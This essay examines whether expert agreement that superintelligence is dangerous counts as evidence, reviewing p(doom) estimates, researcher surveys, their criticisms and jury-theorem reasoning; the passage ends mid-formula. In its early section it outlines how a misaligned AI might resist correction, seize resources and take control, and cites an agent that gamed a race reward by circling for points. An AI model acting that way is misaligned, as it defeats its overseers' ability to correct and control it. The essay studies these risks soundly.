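# Is Expert Consensus on the Danger of Superintelligence Reliable Evidence? How Views Form and Shift in AI Safety

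## The claim that experts agree superintelligence is dangerous

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, but several companies say they aim to build it, and some of the best-known scientists in the field say it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Other people cite the scientists' agreement as a reason to believe the warning. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes an early December Senate speech in which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called AI a product that "leading experts warn could potentially wipe out all of humanity". Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) quotes him conceding that the experts' fears might prove "misplaced" but saying he would "rather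 be safe than sorry". Sanders is not a computer scientist. Like him, most people who hear the claim cannot easily check the reasoning, so they rely on who believes it.

Some eminent experts do not believe superintelligence is dangerous. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two of the scientists now warning about it, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gathered the views of five experts and reported "no consensus" on whether or how AI might end humanity.

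### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a computer system that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) repeats. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but definitions vary widely. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, mean AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, and admit that they have nothing very precise in mind. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told survey respondents that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is much of the way to superintelligence.

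An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential risks from catastrophic ones, which would harm roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave civilisation able to recover. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as existential even if it killed no one.

People in the field summarise their view of the danger as p(doom), a stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Snoswell and colleagues give Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent for extinction within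 three decades. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance "that things go really, really badly", without giving a date or a definition (quoted in *AI Industry Leaders*, by the campaign group ControlAI). Sources also report different figures for the same person. For Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher at the pessimistic extreme, Field gives 99 per cent, Grey and Segerie give 99.9 and Axios gives 99.99, which makes humanity's chance of survival a hundred times smaller in Axios's version than in Field's. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is reporting a "gut feeling".

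### Why a superintelligence might be dangerous

The basic argument for danger starts with how AI systems get their aims. Developers train a system by rewarding results that look right and hope it ends up with the aims they wanted, rather than writing those aims in line by line. This already goes wrong on a small scale. Brookings recounts a case in which developers rewarded an agent for points in a computer race, and the agent learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing. Getting a system's aims to match its makers' intentions is called the alignment problem, and nobody knows how to solve it reliably for systems more capable than people. If such a system's aims were somewhat off, it would have reason to resist correction, because almost any aim is easier to achieve by continuing to run, gaining resources and preventing interference (safety researchers call this tendency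 instrumental convergence). If the system also planned, persuaded and invented better than people do, it would probably prevail, and humanity would lose control of its future or die.

Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern machine learning, are the most eminent people to take this argument seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far more certain than either, and Grey and Segerie list his p(doom) as above 95 per cent. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, responds that defences will develop alongside the threats. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which reconstructs his reasoning from a long interview, he expects personal AI assistants to screen out manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter screens email. He also expects breakthroughs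 to spread through the industry too fast for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, challenge the premise and treat AI as a "normal technology", to be understood in the same way as earlier ones.

### Four claims under one phrase

"Experts agree that superintelligence is dangerous" can mean any of four things, and the evidence for agreement is very different for each.

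1. The serious-work claim: the risk deserves serious work.
2. The probability claim: the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is at least several per cent.
3. The present-methods claim: superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic.
4. The slowdown claim: companies or governments should slow or stop development.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, makes a strong form of the claim that AI risk deserves serious work. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could have signed it in good conscience, because even that is a large risk when everyone's life is at stake.

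Brookings accepted in July 2025 that the world must eventually face the risk, but argued that other harms from AI were more pressing and that there was "plenty of time", because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That reason is weaker now, since within months Amodei wrote that AI produced much of Anthropic's code and was substantially speeding up work on its next systems.

The probability claim has some direct support. Most of the roughly 2,700 researchers in a survey covered by Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) put the risk at 5 per cent or more. The present-methods claim is conditional, but it is easy to confuse with the probability claim because both sound like statements about how likely doom is. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the starkest version: if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI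 this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said something close to it that month. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (reprinted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Grey and Segerie list Christiano's overall p(doom) as 46 per cent, which is consistent with that statement because he may think it quite likely that people will find better methods, or wait.

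A little arithmetic shows how much a single p(doom) can hide. Write S for "someone builds superintelligence with present methods" and C for "catastrophe". Then

P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not S) × P(not S).

Suppose one researcher gives S a 15 per cent chance of happening, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. Her p(doom) is 0.12 + 0.0085, or about 13 per cent. A colleague gives S a 90 per cent chance of happening, with a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does and the same 1 per cent if it doesn't. His p(doom) is 0.126 + 0.001, also about 13 per cent. In a survey they would appear to agree, but she accepts the present-methods claim and he rejects it, and they would presumably want quite different legislation.

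Amodei accepts the serious-work claim but rejects the present-methods claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He objects that the usual argument tacitly assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues one coherent goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers, he reports, find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He still worries that some of the odd behaviour that emerges in training could prove persistent and destructive. He wants limited rules now, and much stronger action only if stronger evidence of imminent danger appears. ControlAI's collection of warnings includes his remark, from the same essay, that the world is "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than it was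 three years earlier. The remark is genuine, but a reader who saw it only in a list of alarmed experts would be unlikely to guess that Amodei disputes the pessimists' central argument.

The slowdown claim is a judgement about what to do, so people can support it for different reasons. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The preamble mentions extinction as well as economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, and The Daily Beast added Bengio. The signatories are unlikely to share the same p(doom). Their number has since passed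 71,000, and almost none of them are AI experts. By Sanders's "safe than sorry" reasoning, even a modest probability is enough to justify a slowdown because the loss would be so large.

In Field's survey of 111 AI professionals, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Those two views are compatible, but someone could cite the first as evidence for an expert consensus or the second as evidence against it. Field also found little agreement within any group or between groups on when to build AGI.

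### Who counts as an expert

Five sorts of people appear in these debates as experts, and they know different things.

Published machine-learning researchers, the usual population for large surveys, know how to train AI systems and where they fail, but many have never studied the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. In Field's sample, 70 per cent of the academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a concept on which the argument depends heavily. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from this unfamiliarity, and people who knew the concept were indeed less inclined to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and it could equally arise because people who find the worry silly do not read up on it.

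AI safety researchers know the arguments and the relevant experiments on deception and control. They also chose to work on AI safety, often because they already took the worry seriously. Field's survey included only about ten of them, most from the fellowship programme that funded it, and they were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than the other respondents.

Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, see systems before the public does and watch the trend from inside. Amodei claims that people who build AI every day have another advantage, which is long experience of seeing clean-sounding theories turn out wrong. But their testimony has limits. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned of extinction. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*,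 accepting that Coxon could speak to what people inside the labs were thinking but objecting that some of his other claims lay outside his expertise. Lab staff may also have money and careers that depend on what the public believes about AI.

Academics in other fields, such as historians, economists and political scientists, often know little about how the models work. Fisher and Severini, who write from a department of government, argue that this matters less than it seems. They say people's views on whether AGI will transform society at all depend on beliefs about how technology has changed over the long run, which engineering knowledge can't settle. In support, they cite Hinton, who has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed".

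Superforecasters, the best of the trained forecasters, have a measured record of unusual accuracy and are practised at turning vague worries into probabilities. But their record consists mostly of questions that resolved within a year or two, and no one has a record of forecasting human extinction.

Work by Koçak and colleagues suggests which of these kinds of knowledge the dispute depends on. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, then compared opposing speakers. On existential risk, the two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe current technology similarly, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the arguments people make in public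 may not be the reasons they hold their beliefs. But if the pattern holds more widely, expertise in how today's systems work mostly concerns facts that both sides already accept. The dispute then involves forecasts and causal judgements about machines that nobody has yet seen, and none of the five groups has an established record of making such judgements.

### Consensus and the establishment view

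A consensus is the agreement of a large majority of a named group on a stated proposition. The word means very little if either the group or the proposition is left out. For example, Brookings reported in one article both an industry consensus that transformative AI was just years away and a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling current approaches would produce general intelligence.

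The claim attributed to experts can change as easily as the group it is attributed to. Less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had declared that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, which is a claim about where to put effort. Guterres turned this into a claim about the size of the threat. Fisher and Severini complain that he also presented it as the assessment of experts in general, when experts were deeply divided.

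An establishment view is the position that a field's leading organisations, funders and senior researchers treat as the default, so that anyone who disagrees has to justify it. A few well-placed people can make a view the default by deciding what to fund, whom to hire and which objections to answer, even if most of the field disagrees or has not thought about it. The default can also vary between institutions. A researcher may have to justify doubting the danger at a safety organisation, or fearing it in a university department that regards the subject as science fiction.

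Once we know which experts agree and on what claim, whether their agreement is evidence for the claim depends on what produced it. If researchers came to fear superintelligence by independently examining the systems and the arguments, each additional researcher who agrees adds some evidence. If they entered the field because they already feared superintelligence, adopted the view from a colleague they admired, or signed a statement written to be easy to sign, agreement among a thousand of them may be little more evidence than agreement among a handful.

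## What surveys of experts have found

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He had polled the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers, and 80 had replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when they thought people would achieve it. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 per cent of his respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

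Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but had drawn a conclusion about whether experts were worried. Somebody who expects superintelligence in 40 years may still think the danger serious enough to start work on now. Russell himself held this view, and as one of the fellows polled he had answered "more than 25 years". The same poll also showed that three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive one day.

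### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, had by then started asking researchers about the danger itself. She has run her Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. In 2016 she wrote to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied, about 21 per cent. The 2022 round drew 738 replies from the same two conferences, about 17 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the much larger round of October 2023. Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

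The team asked about catastrophe in two ways. Every respondent estimated the probability that the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Later, each respondent received one of three versions of a more direct question, chosen at random. The broadest version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another named the cause as human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years. *FAQ* (Grace, October 2025), a defence of her methods, lists the median answers.

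| Wording | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same outcome, through human inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

The 10 per cent figure is odd, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The inconsistency is between groups, since different people answered the two versions of the question. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture.

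A median of 5 per cent means that at least half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or more and at least half gave 5 per cent or less. On the probability claim, these researchers are close to evenly split at the 5 per cent mark, which is some way short of a consensus. Their answers also varied widely. Among the 1,321 people who received the broadest version of the question, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

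Grace and colleagues nevertheless found that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction, so about a third of the whole sample held both views. Respondents agreed more broadly that AI's risks deserve serious work, and most wanted the field to give research on reducing them a higher priority.

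The median estimates of the danger have hardly moved, even as other answers in the survey have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the date by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, yet the typical respondent did not become more worried. Perhaps researchers think the danger has little to do with the date, or perhaps 5 per cent is simply what people tend to write when asked this question.

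The best-known figures for what AI researchers believe are three years old. In October 2025, Grace was still describing the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 paper, put the broadest version of the question to 241 AI models and still used the 2023 researchers as its human baseline.

### When nobody mentions extinction first

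In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) set out to avoid asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024, they invited a random sample of 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers online since 2020 to take a survey. This population is broader than Grace's because it includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The team did not pay participants. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the share of invited people who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited.

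One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4 per cent, or about 126, gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK's announcement of its survey results, answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". This repeats Etzioni's mistake, because the team had asked researchers for their greatest worry, not whether they were worried about the existential threat at all. Homeowners asked what worries them most about their house will name the mortgage or the damp. Hardly any will say fire, though nearly all of them think a fire is possible and pay for insurance against it.

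Grace's survey asks people how likely a given proposition is, so it measures what they say once they consider the matter, which some may never have done before. The UCL survey asks an open-ended question, which measures what is already on people's minds, but it asks for only one answer, so people have no reason to mention their second and third worries. A researcher could consistently put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent in Grace's survey and write "misinformation" in the UCL one.

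Even so, the 3 per cent is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts numbers taken at face value. At least 38 per cent of Grace's respondents gave a 10 per cent chance or more to something as bad as the end of humanity. People who really believed that would be expected to name it as their main worry, yet almost nobody in the UCL sample did. The difference between the samples may explain some of this, and so may distance, since people worry more about this year's frauds than about a disaster decades away. But a good part of the explanation is probably that many respondents gave a probability only because they were asked for one, and it didn't change what they worried about.

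The 3 per cent also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. They sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer, and kept "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separate from existential risk. The three add up to 8.4 per cent, just behind misinformation, if no answer fell into more than one of them. This is a generous upper limit, because the team's example of alignment and control is about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions, which need not involve extinction. A less finely divided list would also have enlarged other categories.

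O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data only partly support this. In their survey, which did not define AGI, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Only 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not think so.

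The two surveys agree fairly well where they cover the same ground. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent of the UCL respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 per cent saw them as roughly equal and 9 per cent saw more risks, which is broadly in line with the 68 per cent of optimists in Grace's sample. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group, 41 per cent, perceived both high risks and high benefits. Researchers in the UCL and AI Impacts surveys seem to hold similar views, although people quote the two surveys against each other. They are hopeful about AI, occupied with its everyday harms, and do not rule out catastrophe when asked about it.

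### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve people's predictions, repeatedly surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters earned that name by ranking in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

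In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

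| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether events would ever reach the 10 per cent threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause such a disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

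Separate scenarios have an advantage over Grace's format because they hold constant the speed of progress, one of the disagreements that a single p(doom) can hide. But readers must decide how likely each scenario is before they can get an overall probability from the table. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities and the rapid one had probability *p*, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be roughly 2 + 8*p* per cent (medians do not combine exactly). A reader who gives the rapid scenario one chance in four would get about 4 per cent.

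An earlier LEAP report shows how easily a survey result can be misreported. It seemed to give a value for *p*, but the institute had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as closest to reality. The average expert answered 23 per cent. The report gave this as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. If every panellist were certain that the panel would split 23 to 77, the average answer would be 23 per cent even with no uncertainty about the state of AI. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, some of them in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

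LEAP also defines catastrophe differently from Grace. LEAP would count a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild. Grace would exclude that disaster but include a permanent loss of human control without any deaths. In Grey and Segerie's terms, LEAP measures catastrophic risk rather than existential risk. Sudden extinction would also meet LEAP's threshold, so the probability a forecaster gives it must be no higher than the probability she gives LEAP's catastrophe. The institute's summary omits the number of experts who answered, so it is hard to tell how much a few different panellists would change the medians.

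*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure means very little without the survey's sample, response rate and exact question. "Slowing" can mean anything from a worldwide moratorium to a longer testing period before release, and a researcher might support one and strongly oppose the other.

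### Criticisms of the AI Impacts surveys

About 85 per cent of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 did not answer. If worried people answer more readily, the medians are too high. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would raise extinction. Few people dropped out after starting. Of those who answered anything, 95 per cent reached the final page, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. She also does not think a 15 per cent response rate is low for such a survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 per cent, but predicted only about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

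Her best evidence comes from people with no stake in the subject. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only about a tenth called the topic a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as in the full sample. AI safety researchers probably do answer more often than others, but excluding everyone who might be one does not change the median.

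That rules out the theory that committed worriers produced the result, but it can't settle what non-respondents think. Suppose that half of the respondents gave at least 5 per cent, and that respondents make up 15 per cent of the population. The share of the whole population who would give at least 5 per cent could then be anything from 7.5 per cent, if no non-respondents would, to 92.5 per cent, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, so it is more useful to ask how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to change the result substantially. For the overall share to drop from a half to a quarter, only about 21 per cent of non-respondents could hold the view, compared with 50 per cent of respondents.

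Grace looked for differences of this kind and found modest ones. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but they make up only around a tenth of the population surveyed. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part somewhat less than average and saw more risk, so their lower participation reduces the survey's estimate of risk. Researchers can look up traits like these, but they can't look up the trait that matters most, which is impatience with the whole subject. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and she estimates from a tiny informal poll that such people might account for at most a tenth of non-respondents.

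Answers from an audience that chose to attend a talk on the subject illustrate how strong self-selection can affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of Grace's broadest question. Before the discussion began, their median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent, and their mean was 50.5. Self-selection can't explain the whole gap between these answers and Grace's, because the wording, answer format, date and kind of people also differed. Still, Grace's sample looks very different from an audience that came out of interest.

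Critics have also objected to how the questions were framed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction is not a neutral way to find out what they think. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the format treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are. Grace replies that she used four wordings to test whether the framing affected the answers and got similar results, and that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, but argues that rough guesses are enough to disprove the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

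She concedes that framing affects the forecasts, and its effect on dates is large. In 2023, people who named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of being feasible put it 17 years away. The answers of people who instead gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better than humans by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The answers about risk vary much less with wording. But all four wordings of the risk question mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so comparing them cannot show how much mentioning extinction affects the answers. UCL's open question, which did not mention extinction, comes nearest to testing this, and almost no respondents raised the subject.

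Grace points out another ambiguity in her own questions. They cover outcomes other than literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Journalists who shorten the result to a "5 per cent risk of extinction" may be attributing to many researchers a fear they do not have.

Other critics point to who runs the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and Scientific American discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort where they do the most good and has become increasingly interested in AI. Respondents might recognise the names and answer accordingly, or the surveyors might lean towards results that suit their funders. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. The response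 rates were all between 8 and 9 per cent before reminders, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment. She also notes that the median was the same in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. She says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and she spends much of it paying respondents $50 each so that unconcerned people will bother to answer.

I find no sign in any of this that the surveyors tilted the answers.

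Researchers' affiliations matter more in the choice of what to ask. A group that studies extinction asked about extinction, while a centre for responsible innovation asked an open question and received answers mostly about irresponsible uses of AI. Even if both teams are honest, their surveys can give readers opposite impressions of the same profession.

The last criticism is that people who rarely deal with small probabilities may write "5 per cent" when they mean something closer to one in a million. Grace cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who showed respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format. A drop of that size would turn 5 per cent into roughly 1 in 20 million.

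Grace doubts that this undermines her result. She argues that someone who means 0.0001 per cent but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, whereas many respondents gave 10 per cent or far more. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. And if careful thought about small probabilities removed the worry, she would expect people who had thought a lot about advanced AI to give lower figures, but their figures are similar or somewhat higher.

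Her argument works for people who have a tiny number in mind and write a larger one, but it is weaker for people who have no number in mind. For them 5 per cent is a comfortable answer, low enough to sound sober and high enough to show that they take the matter seriously. Grace's best defence against the charge of non-response is that researchers who could barely remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. But those researchers can't have got that figure from studying the question, so their answers add very little evidence about the danger, even if they report their opinions accurately.

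None of these surveys tested the present-methods claim, because none asked experts to assume that people build superintelligence with today's techniques. The table shows what each survey did test.

| Survey | Respondents | Result | Proposition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows (41% response) | 67.5% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years, 25% never | When superintelligence will arrive |
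| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors (15% response) | Median risk of 5% or 10%, depending on wording | The probability claim |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same authors | Broad support for giving risk research a higher priority | The serious-work claim |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors (4.3% of those invited) | 3.4% of written answers named existential risk | Whether existential risk is researchers' greatest worry |
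| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | LEAP's AI experts | Median of 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | The probability claim, for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people |

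## When agreement among experts is evidence

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim if the experts would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If ten engineers each inspect a bridge and all report a crack, the bridge probably has one. But if nine of them only read the tenth engineer's report, their agreement adds little to the evidence from that one inspection. A survey of AI researchers counts how many hold a view but doesn't record how many of them examined the evidence themselves.

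### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed how a group can be far more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that judges vote on a yes-or-no question, that each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that whether one judge is right doesn't affect whether another is. A majority of 11 judges will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to settle closer to 60 per cent, so it is less likely to fall below half. The majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty whenever the judges are independent and all have the same chance of being right, provided that chance is above one half.

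The same arithmetic makes larger panels less accurate when each judge is usually wrong. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority on a panel of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time, and the majority on a panel of 101 about 2 per cent. Most experts presumably do better than chance across all the questions in their field. But on some questions the available evidence misleads nearly everyone, and a larger panel is then more likely to reach the wrong answer.

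Independence is hard to achieve, even among people who never influence each other. Jurors who vote by secret ballot cannot copy one another, but if they have all heard the same lying witness, they will tend to be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a revised theorem that allows for shared evidence. In this version, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but even an infinitely large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

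For example, suppose the evidence in some field points to the right answer 80 per cent of the time. When it does, each expert has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and when it misleads, each has a 30 per cent chance. A single expert is then right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of the time. The majority of a large group of these experts is wrong 20 per cent of the time, however large the group, because most of them are wrong whenever the evidence they share is misleading. If they were equally accurate but judged independently, the majority would almost never be wrong.

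The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer. The present-methods claim has one, although testing it directly could be disastrous. The slowdown claim depends partly on how much risk is acceptable and what people would give up to avoid it. Counting expert votes on that claim makes sense only if there is a fact about what governments ought to do and AI researchers are good at recognising it.

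### What one more expert adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If an expert would endorse a claim 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each independent endorsement of this kind multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise someone's confidence from 10 per cent to about 86 per cent. Five multiply the odds by about 7.6, which would raise the same person's confidence to only about 46 per cent.

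The likelihood ratio of an expert's answer depends on what the expert would have said if the claim were false. Any researchers in Grace's surveys who wrote "5 per cent" only because it was a comfortable answer would have written it whether the danger was large or negligible. Their answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a few thousand of them would leave the odds unchanged.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applied the same reasoning to a layperson who faces two rival experts and wonders whether to side with the one who has more supporters. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Write H for the claim, X for "the first expert endorses it" and Y for "the second expert endorses it". The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

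[P(X given H) ÷ P(X given not H)] × [P(Y given X and H) ÷ P(Y given X and not H)].

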